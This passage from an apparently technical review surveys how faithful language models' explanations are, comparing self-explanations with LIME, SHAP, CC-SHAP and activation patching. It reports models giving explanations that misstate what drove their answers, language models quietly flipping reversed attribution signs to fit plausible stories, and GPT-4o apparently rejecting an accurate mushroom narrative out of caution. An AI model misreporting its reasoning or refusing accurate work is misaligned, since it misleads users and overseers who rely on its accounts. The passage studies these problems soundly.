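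Across all the reviews, deleting a single word left the number unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words with the scores first and 54.5 per cent with the answer first. Occlusion therefore gave most words in the first case a score of zero and had to rank them at random. One test correlates a method's word scores with the effect of deleting each word, so occlusion should get a perfect 1 by definition. It got 0.00 and −0.02 because random tie-breaking dominated the result. LIME and ChatGPT also scored about zero, but their tie is not evidence that they perform equally well, because the test also failed to separate them from occlusion, the best method at predicting single deletions.

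Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should be less affected because they involve deleting several words at once, but they are calculated from the same rounded number. Huang and colleagues also report no results for deleting randomly chosen words, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.27 would have resulted from deleting any set of words of the same size.

ChatGPT's word scores were rounded too. It used an average of only 2.7 different scores per review when it gave the scores before its answer, and 5.7 when it gave them afterwards. Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by showing ChatGPT examples with finer scores, but it copied some of those scores. After seeing "great" scored at 0.825, it gave the word the same score in a new review. Some scores were also hard to interpret as reasons. ChatGPT labelled one review negative, presumably because the review said that even fans of Japanese animation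 would find the film "a challenge". But it gave its highest score, 0.6, to "animation" and gave "challenge" 0.4. Both scores were positive, although the prompt specified negative numbers for negative sentiment.

Huang and colleagues blame the tests more than the model. They point out that a person also couldn't say precisely how much one word in twenty had affected their opinion of a review. This is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT's rounded scores, but it doesn't make them faithful. The defence also doesn't apply to LIME, which needs only a numerical output that responds to small changes in the input. The probability of the word "positive" would probably have responded more than a confidence score that ChatGPT wrote as text.

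### Letting the model answer "unknown"

Madsen and colleagues avoided confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words it needed to determine the sentiment of a review, then replaced those words with a marker meaning "redacted". In a new chat, they asked for the sentiment again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model could no longer classify the review, they counted the list as faithful. The new chat matters because a model that can still see the earlier conversation may answer "unknown" just to match its list.

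In one of their examples, Llama 2 70B, a large open model from Meta, labelled a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly negative and listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words. With both words redacted, it still answered "negative", so its list failed the test. The rest of the review complained that an Australian story seemed to be set in America and that its Australian hero had an Irish accent. "Awful" and "worst" may well have influenced the original answer, but the model could still judge the review without them, contrary to its explanation.

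They tested two other types of explanation in the same way. For a redaction, the model blanks out the important words itself. For a counterfactual, it edits the input to reverse its own answer. For example, after Llama 2 70B rejected a job applicant, it changed the degree on the CV from biology to computer science, then accepted the edited CV in a new chat.

On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type of explanation for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were reliable only on film reviews. Its word lists were reliable only on two other tasks. One tested whether one text follows from another, and the other used very simple stories in which only a person and a place matter, so the important words are easy to name. Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations, except for Falcon. Rewording the prompts had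 little effect on Llama 2 70B's results, so phrasing probably doesn't explain these differences.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. This is sound advice for anyone choosing a model, since good results on one task evidently don't carry over to another. But some kinds of explanation pass the test more easily than others. When asked to make the Ned Kelly review positive with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 70B wrote an almost entirely new review praising the film. The new review passed because the model then answered "positive", but it doesn't show which words had made the original negative. Pass rates for counterfactual rewrites like this one are therefore not directly comparable with pass rates for word lists.

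They also didn't run LIME or any other attribution method, so their results cannot show whether an attribution would have been more faithful. They dropped every input the model misclassified, which was a large share of the inputs for some models and tasks.

### Comparisons with gradients and attention

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared word lists that models wrote on request with attention weights and two gradient methods. They kept the misclassified inputs, masked the same number of words for each method, and checked whether the prediction changed. They found the attention and gradient attributions more faithful than the word lists.

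Fayyaz and colleagues think poor accuracy may explain why earlier comparisons were inconclusive. Before further training, the open models they tested performed close to chance on e-SNLI and on a fact-checking task. A model that gives nearly every input the same label will keep giving that label whichever words the researcher masks, so the test cannot separate good lists of words from bad ones. They therefore also trained the open models on each task.

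This training may have put self-explanations at a disadvantage. For Llama 3 8B on e-SNLI, the overlap between the model's lists and human highlights fell from 43 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the 27 for random words. The overlap for gradient × input rose from 45 to 49. Overlap with human highlights measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but a drop to near chance suggests that training the model to output labels may have damaged its ability to write lists.

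Brandl and Eberle (2024) viewed self-explanations more favourably in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They asked Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, to select the words that supported their answers on film reviews, news reports about forced labour and claims about climate change. The selections were faithful in tests that altered the input. Gradient-based attributions tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens instead. These attributions may be correct, because a chat model needs such tokens to work out what the prompt is asking, but they would be little use to someone who wanted to know what in a review had made it negative.

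The two studies used different models, tasks and attribution methods, and neither included LIME. For film reviews and forced labour, Brandl and Eberle requested explanations only for correct answers. Whether attributions or self-written lists are more faithful seems to depend on these choices, so neither result supports a general ranking.

Nobody appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison with LIME on the leading chat models of 2026. The 2023 result describes an old version of ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether current models are any better at scoring the importance of words. A new study could use token probabilities instead of rounded confidences wherever a service provides them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion based on the log-probability of a generated token, and uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency among its tests. *Not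 All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares attributions with self-explanations by how well they let an observer predict the model's behavior.

### LIME and model size

Madsen and colleagues mostly found that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, so it matters whether LIME also improves with size. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) ran LIME on four versions of DeBERTaV3, a language model used for classification. They used 100 inputs from each of three datasets: e-SNLI, MNLI, which has similar sentence pairs, and CoS-E, which has common-sense questions with five possible answers. Overlap is the number of words that both LIME and human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

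| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, smallest model | Comprehensiveness, largest model | Overlap, smallest model | Overlap, largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 0.785 | 0.823 | no highlights | no highlights |
| e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.778 | 0.282 | 0.256 |
| CoS-E | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.233 | 0.230 |

Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets. But each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so only the increase on CoS-E is clearly larger than the noise. The largest model may have scored higher there because it was more confident in its answers, not because its explanations were better. A predicted probability cannot fall by more than its starting value, so a more confident model can get a higher score.

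Heyen and colleagues found it more striking that LIME's explanations of the larger models overlapped no more with human ones, even though those models were more accurate. They take this as a sign that LIME does not match what the models are doing. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a more accurate model doesn't have to use the words that people would highlight.

They also found lower comprehensiveness when the correct label was "neutral", probably because two unrelated sentences are still unrelated after some words are deleted. LIME can score worse on such pairs even when it has found the right words. The largest model had 304 million parameters, so we can infer little from the study about chat models hundreds of times that size.

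### FeatureSHAP against a language model's judgement

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution with a newer language model on a different test. Its method, FeatureSHAP, calculates Shapley values for whole sections of a prompt, such as one requirement or one block of code. It deletes sections in different combinations and measures how similar each new output is to the original output. Grouping 200 tokens into eight sections reduces the number of combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

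They inserted a section from an unrelated prompt and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. The inserted section had no effect in these cases, so a good explanation should give it a score near zero. They compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and divided a total score of 1 among the sections. The table gives the average score of the inserted section, so lower is better.

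| Task | Model explained | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Writing code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Writing code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Writing code | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarising code | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Summarising code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
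| Summarising code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarising code | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of the eight rows, and the other two showed no significant difference. The six include the last row, even though FeatureSHAP's average there is slightly worse. The statistical test for that row compares the methods prompt by prompt. FeatureSHAP gave the useless section a score of exactly zero at least half the time, but a few high scores raised its average.

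The gaps are tiny compared with the random scores, and the test favours FeatureSHAP, which measures importance by deleting sections. Vitale and colleagues kept only prompts where adding the section changed nothing, so deleting it from the full prompt also changes nothing. FeatureSHAP's scores for the section can differ from zero only because the section sometimes matters when other sections are missing.

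GPT-5-mini was also explaining other models' outputs, so its scores were not self-explanations. It could spot a stray sentence about binary search in a prompt about text processing without knowing how the other model behaved. As Vitale and colleagues point out, its scores are judgements about the text, whereas FeatureSHAP's scores come from running the model. The distinction would matter most if a model relied on a section that looked irrelevant or ignored one that looked essential, but their test included neither case.

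They also asked 37 people, about half of them PhD students, to rate FeatureSHAP's explanations of six outputs. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both usefulness and what they call faithfulness. But to measure faithfulness, they asked whether the highlighted sections seemed the most important ones. People can only judge that from their own reading of the prompt, so the ratings measured plausibility. One participant worried that relying on the highlights might lead people to accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

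## Using attributions to check natural-language explanations

An attribution method can score how much each input word influenced any output of a language model, including the model's explanation of its answer. Researchers can therefore score the input words twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. If the answer depended mainly on "film" but the explanation depended mainly on "not" and "bad", the explanation is suspect. This check doesn't require a planted hint, and unlike comprehensiveness and sufficiency, it works on explanations written in ordinary prose.

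### The feature-importance agreement test

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) proposed an early version of the check. The paper first considered pipelines, in which a second network chooses the answer from the explanation alone, as in one of the e-SNLI designs. Pipelines work poorly on common-sense questions. For example, when the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, one human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." That sentence and the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" aren't enough to work out what the question was. On one version of the dataset, a network given only human explanations chose the right answer 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for a network that was also given the question.

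A single model that writes both the answer and the explanation avoids this loss, but its two outputs need not have anything to do with each other. It could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore tested whether both outputs depend on the same words:

1. Use gradients to score each input word's importance for the answer, and again for the explanation.
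2. Remove the words that matter most to the explanation, retrain the model on what is left, and measure how far the accuracy of its answers falls.
3. Remove the words that matter most to the answer, retrain, and measure how far the quality of the explanations falls.

One test removes the words that matter to a model's answer or its explanation and checks whether the other also gets worse, as it should if both rely on the same words. Another adds random noise to the input and checks whether answers and explanations get worse at the same noise levels. The tests measure an explanation's quality by how much it helps another trained model find the correct answer.

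Versions of T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, did well on both tests for both e-SNLI and the common-sense questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues claim only that these properties are necessary for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, found the good results surprising and suspect that loose thresholds and untested design choices contributed to them. Like ROAR, the agreement test requires retraining the model. It also gives a result for a whole dataset, so it can't identify which explanations are suspect.

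### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the two sets of scores directly and rates each explanation separately, without retraining:

1. Calculate a Shapley value φ for each input word's contribution to the answer.
2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, so that each one has its own list of values for the input words.
3. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values in its list, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|. This keeps the signs but puts all the lists on the same scale.
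4. Average the explanation's lists into one. If the answer has several words, average its lists too.
5. Compare the two resulting lists, a for the answer and e for the explanation, by their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / [ √(Σ aⱼ²) · √(Σ eⱼ²) ]

The score is 1 if the answer and the explanation depend on the input words in the same proportions, and 0 if the two lists of attributions are unrelated. It is negative if words that make the answer more likely tend to make the explanation less likely.

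Take "The film was not bad" again, and let "film", "not" and "bad" vary. In the original classifier "film" has no effect, so the Shapley values are 0, 0.25 and 0.05, which become 0, 0.83 and 0.17 after step 3. Now suppose a language model gives the same probabilities and explains its answer with "Not reverses bad". The values for the explanation might be:

| Word of the explanation | "film" | "not" | "bad" | After step 3 |
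| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| "reverses" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| "bad" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 |
| Average | | | | 0, 0.48, 0.52 |

CC-SHAP is then (0.83 × 0.48 + 0.17 × 0.52) / (0.85 × 0.71) = 0.81. If the model instead returned 0.8 for every review containing "film", the answer's list would be 1, 0, 0. The same explanation would score 0, which correctly marks it as suspect.

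Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. These are the average scores on e-SNLI for explanations written after the answer:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

They emphasise that chat versions mostly score higher than base versions, but all the scores are close to zero. Either the explanations relied on quite different words from the answers, or the measurements were too noisy to detect the overlap. Noise is a real possibility because they estimated the Shapley values from only about twice as many altered copies of the input as it had tokens. They found no relation between CC-SHAP and model size.

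Seven existing tests, run on the same models and examples, gave widely different results. Depending on the test, between 1 and 65 per cent of Llama 2 7B's explanations on e-SNLI counted as faithful. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0 or 100 per cent on several tests because its answers hardly change when its input does. This earns a perfect score on a test that penalises changed answers and the worst score on one that expects them. CC-SHAP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether an edit flips the answer. But it takes about four minutes per example, whereas a hidden-cue test needs only two runs of the model.

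Researchers have made similar comparisons for models that answer questions about images. In the master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) used integrated gradients and modified a model so that its explanations had to rely more on the computation behind its answers. This should have raised the similarity score, but on one dataset the score rose only for the words of the question, and on another it rose for neither the words nor the image. In a later study, Parcalabescu and Frank found that image-and-text models were less self-consistent than text models because the image mattered more to their explanations than to their answers.

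### Training models towards agreement

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced SHAP with LIME to make the comparison practical on a large scale. They ran LIME with 500 altered copies of each input, and also used a version of integrated gradients. Their collection covers more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, from two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five explanations for each answer.

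Cosine similarity barely distinguished between the five explanations. With LIME on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's least consistent explanation averaged 0.08 and its most consistent 0.09. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the words' scores, ranged from 0.05 to 0.32, which is why Admoni and colleagues prefer it. A wider range doesn't prove that a measure is better, since LIME's random copies would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five scores even if the explanations were equally good. But this noise can't fully explain the range, because integrated gradients uses no random copies and still gave rank correlations from 0.34 to 0.49.

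The more serious problem is that the two attribution methods usually picked different explanations as the best. Over 10,880 ECQA examples, LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random orderings of five explanations would agree just as much on average. If someone used these scores to choose a model's most trustworthy explanation, the result would therefore depend heavily on the attribution method.

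Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each question, the preferred text was the explanation whose word scores best matched those of the answer, and the rejected text was the one whose scores matched worst. These are the results for the 8-billion model on new ECQA questions, measured with LIME:

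| Training | Average rank correlation | Accuracy of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.182 | 70.3% |
| Imitating the preferred explanations only | 0.107 | 71.5% |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected explanations | 0.206 | 69.7% |

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected explanations improved agreement between the explanations and the attributions, while training the model to imitate the preferred explanations reduced it. The improvement carried over to other question sets, and three annotators found the explanations about as plausible as before.

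But the gains are small, and Admoni and colleagues report them as percentages that make them look larger. On a set of easy science questions, they say training nearly doubled the score of the least consistent explanations, but that score rose from −0.019 to 0.018. For the 3-billion-parameter model on ECQA, a 92.8 per cent increase in cosine similarity was a rise from 0.011 to 0.021. They also say the pattern held for a Qwen model, but its lowest rank correlation went from 0.1083 to 0.1087, which is no improvement in practice.

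More importantly, training a model to improve agreement measured with LIME did little to improve agreement measured with integrated gradients or KernelSHAP. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. They reject the possibility that the model merely learned to exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity also rose even though they trained only on rank correlation. But they calculated both measures from the same LIME scores, so a quirk of LIME could raise both.

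### Audits of financial models

With tabular data, an auditor can ask a model whether a feature raises or lowers its prediction and compare the reply with the feature's SHAP values. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without training on the task, the models used 21 features to estimate the probability that a borrower would repay a loan. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. They also gave each model one feature name at a time and asked whether that feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

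The paper compares the models' replies with SHAP for only two features. For the credit grade, all three models' replies matched SHAP. All three replied that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against repayment, but SHAP gave high ratios a positive contribution in Gemma 2 9B. One mismatch in six comparisons is weak support for the paper's claim that the models' explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP.

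*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, December 2025), an audit by the same group, is more informative. The group tested four models on three tasks: predicting which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay, and which finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences expire. For each numerical feature, they calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. They labelled the feature's effect positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. The table gives the share of features for which the model's reply matched this label, averaged over the three tasks.

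| Model | Reply only | Reply with a short reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing among three options would match 33 per cent of the time, so two of the models did no better than chance when they weren't asked for a reason, and Qwen was below chance even when it was. With a reason, agreement rose in only seven of the twelve combinations of model and task and fell in four, although AlMarri and colleagues call the benefit of asking for one consistent.

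The auditors asked what impact a feature "will have on the classification task", and the prompt gave only the feature's name, not any of the model's predictions. A sensible reply is a guess about companies or borrowers in general, so we can't conclude that the models misdescribed their own decisions. AlMarri and colleagues themselves suspect that words such as "profit" or "liabilities" in the names shaped the replies.

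The word "positive" was also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is bankruptcy, so a feature that keeps a company solvent has a negative effect on the prediction. A model might label that feature positive, meaning good for the company. This would produce the kind of error AlMarri and colleagues highlight, where Qwen and Mistral labeled their most important bankruptcy features positive but SHAP showed strong negative effects. Agreement was higher in the loan task, where the positive class is repayment and the two meanings coincide. With a reason, 25 of 48 replies matched there, compared with 29 of 80 for bankruptcy.

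The SHAP values are uncertain too. The auditors estimated them from only four random orders of the features and five typical rows of data, because even this took about 110,000 queries for each model and task. Many of the bankruptcy features are ratios calculated from the same company accounts, so changing them independently produces combinations that no real company could have. On the licence task, Llama and Qwen ranked workers slightly worse than chance. If their predictions were mostly noise, their features may have had no consistent effects to describe. The low agreement is still a good reason for a bank not to rely on such statements without testing the model, whether the error was in the statements or the SHAP values.

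### Agreement is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, meaning how well a model's outputs fit together, rather than of faithfulness. They say the same of earlier tests that alter the input. A network could use different parameters for the answer and the explanation, even if both depended on the same words. They think judging faithfulness requires examining the model's internals, and that even then it is unclear how far the two computations could differ before the explanation became unfaithful.

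The "not bad" example shows how a false explanation can get a good score. If a language model behaved like the classifier that adds a fixed amount for each word, and wrote "Not reverses bad", CC-SHAP could again be 0.81 even though the model never reverses anything, because the comparison covers which words the model used but not how it used them.

A false denial could also score well. Suppose a model relies on "film" and explains, "The word 'film' played no part." The model would be unlikely to write this if "film" were missing from the review, so both the answer and the explanation depend on that word. If a model that ignores "film" wrote the same sentence, the explanation would be true but would probably score badly. Parcalabescu and Frank treat similar contributions as a necessary condition for faithfulness. That condition is reasonable for explanations that list the main reasons for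 an answer, but it fails for those that say what didn't matter.

Errors in the attributions also affect the score. If SHAP misses a word that influenced the answer, an explanation that correctly cites the word may get a low score, and one that omits it may get a high score if SHAP misses the word in both lists. A low score is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, for instance by deleting the word and asking the model again, but not enough to reject it.

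### Activation patching

Yeo and colleagues propose replacing SHAP with activation patching, which measures the effect of the numbers that a model computes between input and output. At each of its layers, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Yeo and colleagues' measure, Causal Faithfulness, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input and save all the hidden states.
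2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the second run, but put back the saved hidden state for one token at one layer. Record how far the probability of the original answer recovers.
4. Do this for every token and layer, which gives a grid of effects.
5. Make another grid for the original explanation, averaging over its words, and take the cosine similarity of the two grids.

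In one of their examples, the text describes girls decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether the curtains are red. Replacing "blue" with "red" changes the right answer from no to yes. Suppose this lowers the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.2, and restoring one hidden state raises it to 0.6. The effect of that state is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

Patching uses an ordinary sentence as its altered text, which avoids SHAP's problem with unnatural inputs. Yeo and colleagues tested both methods on statements that a small Gemma 2 model had correctly judged to be sensible or senseless. Replacing a few words turned one kind of statement into the other, so those words should have had high scores in both versions. Patching scored them above the rest in nearly 95 per cent of cases, while SHAP did so for both versions in only about half. But the test favours patching,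 because the replaced words are the only difference between its two runs, so restoring their hidden states is almost bound to have an effect.

They then compared the measures on six versions of Gemma 2, using 100 examples from each of three datasets. These are the results on common-sense questions (CoS-E) and on the statements:

| Model | CC-SHAP, CoS-E | Causal Faithfulness, CoS-E | CC-SHAP, statements | Causal Faithfulness, statements |
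| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 2B chat | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 9B | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 9B chat | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 27B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 27B chat | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Every chat model scored higher on Causal Faithfulness than the base model of the same size, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. CC-SHAP scores show no such trend with size, and the largest chat model scored lowest on CoS-E. These CC-SHAP scores are far higher than those Parcalabescu and Frank reported for other models, none of which exceeded 0.35 on the three tasks in their main table. A CC-SHAP score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the same researchers have measured other models in the same way.

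Models with higher Causal Faithfulness also tended to give explanations that GPT-4o rated as more plausible. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample included only six models. The pattern may just reflect that larger chat models do better on most measures.

Patching requires a replacement with the same number of tokens as the original words. It provides no information about the words before the replacement, because the model processes them identically in both runs. For an input of 30 tokens and a model with 40 layers, one grid takes 1,200 runs. Like gradients, patching doesn't work on closed models.

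The choice of words to replace is a bigger limitation. For e-SNLI and CoS-E, Yeo and colleagues replaced words that human annotators had marked as important. If the annotators had marked "not bad" but the model relied on "film", the test would change only "not bad". It could miss the model's reliance on "film", which is the kind of hidden shortcut that people most want an explanation to disclose.

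Patching examines more of the computation than SHAP. For the question about the river that runs through Austria's capital, it could show that a hidden state in the middle layers matters to both the answer and the explanation, but not whether that state represents Vienna or the Danube. Yeo and colleagues accept that nobody can establish complete faithfulness without reverse-engineering the model's billions of parameters.

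## Turning attribution scores into prose

Many people who need an explanation can't make sense of a table of SHAP values. Some systems therefore compute the scores and then use a template or a language model to rewrite them as sentences. Anyone with the scores can check the sentences against them, which isn't possible with a model's explanation of its own output.

### From scores to sentences

SHAP or LIME scores the features of one input, and the software keeps the few with the largest absolute scores. A template is the simplest way to put these into words. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) sort the features into those that support the prediction and those that count against it. Their template describes each number as above or below average and lists the supporting features,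 in order of importance, after the word "because". In one example, the model predicts that a telephone customer will change companies, and the text gives the reasons as a month-to-month contract, a fibre-optic connection, a lack of technical support and high monthly charges. It adds that low total charges counted against the prediction.

A template like this cannot add a feature that has no score or reverse a sign, but it omits the sizes of the scores. A reader could also take "because" to introduce the customer's own reasons for leaving, although the scores concern the model's prediction.

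A language model writes more fluently and can include the size of each feature's effect. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) give GPT-4o each feature's name, value and SHAP score, along with a line about what the model being explained predicts. For one house, the living area of 2,090 square feet had a score of 16,382.07 and the second floor had a score of 16,216.99. GPT-4o wrote that the living space increased the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor by about $16,200. Writing and grading a text cost less than half a cent.

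*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) compared two ways of turning attribution scores into prose, templates and instructions to a language model, and had people evaluate the results. Slack, Krishna and colleagues published TalkToModel, a conversational system, in 2023. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, describe it as a framework built on SHAP and LIME that lets users ask questions about a model.

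### One forecast, two explanations

In an example from *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts that a French household will use 175.44 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity next week. The SHAP scores start from a base value of 152 kWh.

| Feature | Value | SHAP score (kWh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption last week | 163.10 kWh | +12.34 |
| Week of the year | 42 | −8.12 |
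| Consumption two weeks ago | 158.90 kWh | −5.21 |
| Consumption three weeks ago | 171.20 kWh | +3.45 |
| Public holidays in the week | 1 | +2.89 |

An accurate explanation might be, "Last week's consumption raised the forecast by about 12 kWh, the week of the year lowered it by about 8, and the public holiday raised it by about 3."

The language model's explanation in the paper gives the same three numbers but adds causes. It suggests the week lowers the forecast because "Autumn weather may reduce heating/cooling needs", and holidays raise it because people spend more time at home. Both suggestions are plausible, but nothing in the scores supports them. The forecasting model received a week number but no temperatures. Its training data covered only about 140 weeks, so week 42 occurred two or three times, and the household may have been away then.

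Even the accurate version can mislead by omission. SHAP scores should add up to the difference between the forecast and the base value, which is 23.44 kWh here, but the five listed scores add up to only 5.35 kWh. The other 18.09 kWh would have to come from consumption in four earlier weeks, whose scores are missing from the prompt. (The example may be made up, since its feature values match none of the three weeks in the study.) Any text that covers only the top few features can have this problem, so it should state how much of the prediction it leaves unexplained.

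### Counting rank, sign and value errors

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the checking of narratives against SHAP scores. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP table and records each feature's importance rank, whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction, and the feature's value if the narrative gives one. A program then compares these records with the table. Rank, sign and value accuracy are each the fraction of recorded entries that are correct.

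Suppose a narrative covers the first four features in the electricity table. It wrongly ranks consumption two weeks ago above the week of the year, wrongly states that consumption three weeks ago lowered the forecast, and correctly gives two values. Rank accuracy is 2/4, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place. Sign accuracy is 3/4 and value accuracy is 2/2.

"Value" here means the feature's own value, such as 163.10 kWh, not its score. A narrative could therefore give the contribution of last week's consumption as 30 kWh instead of 12 and still pass all three tests.

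The method flagged all 60 narratives in which the researchers had deliberately put the kinds of errors it is designed to detect, and only 1 of 53 correct ones. They then used it on narratives that four language models wrote about football matches, credit applicants and students. Sign accuracy was at least 0.96 for every model, about the same as for narratives the researchers wrote. Rank accuracy was lower, from about 0.82 for Llama 3 70B to over 0.90 for GPT-4o. It also depended on the prompt, ranging across the models from 0.82 to 0.93 with detailed instructions and from 0.64 to 0.80 with brief ones.

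The most worrying result came from a test in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the sign of every score before giving the table to four language models. An accurate report would have kept the reversed signs, but the models changed between 15 and 31 per cent of them back, compared with the roughly 4 per cent expected from ordinary errors. In the student data, they did this most often with the number of classes a student had previously failed, apparently because it made no sense for past failures to help someone pass.

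An explanation is most useful when a model relies on something absurd, such as the patient's ID number in the medical dataset mentioned earlier. But a language model is also most likely to replace the strange score with a sensible story in these cases. The check would catch the changed sign, but a user who sees only the prose would not notice it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same three measures to track how narratives improve as a system of language-model agents corrects them over several rounds.

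Added causes are harder to check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call them "assumptions", treat them as separate from faithfulness, and tell the language model to include them. As a rough test of whether an assumption is reasonable, they measure its perplexity, which is higher for sentences to which a language model assigns a lower probability. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they edited 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five, but it did not rise consistently when they reversed the scores, probably because the models produced a plausible reason for the false sign. Perplexity can at best show that a cause is believable, and the claim about autumn weather would pass easily whether or not it was related to the forecast.

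### Explingo's automatic grader

Zytek and colleagues use GPT-4o to write narratives and to grade them. The grader marks a narrative as accurate if the feature values, the SHAP scores and their directions are all correct, so unlike the previous method, it checks the sizes of the scores. It also grades completeness and how well the style matches a few samples the user supplies. A simple formula gives shorter narratives a higher grade. If the overall grade is too low, the system can show the user a graph instead.

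The grader's accuracy marks agreed with human ones on 48 of 50 test narratives (96 per cent). It accepted one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. The agreement rate is probably too high, because the researchers adjusted the grader's prompt on these same 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95 per cent.

The grader, GPT-4o, made some mistakes on new narratives. One narrative correctly reported that, according to the model, broad gills and a lack of odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous, but GPT-4o marked it inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms. It may also have checked the claim against facts about mushrooms instead of the attribution scores, much as the models in the reversed-sign test relied on prior assumptions instead of the table. In one set of narratives about computer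 files, every text got zero for accuracy, perhaps because they used words such as "larger" and the grader had no information about typical file sizes.

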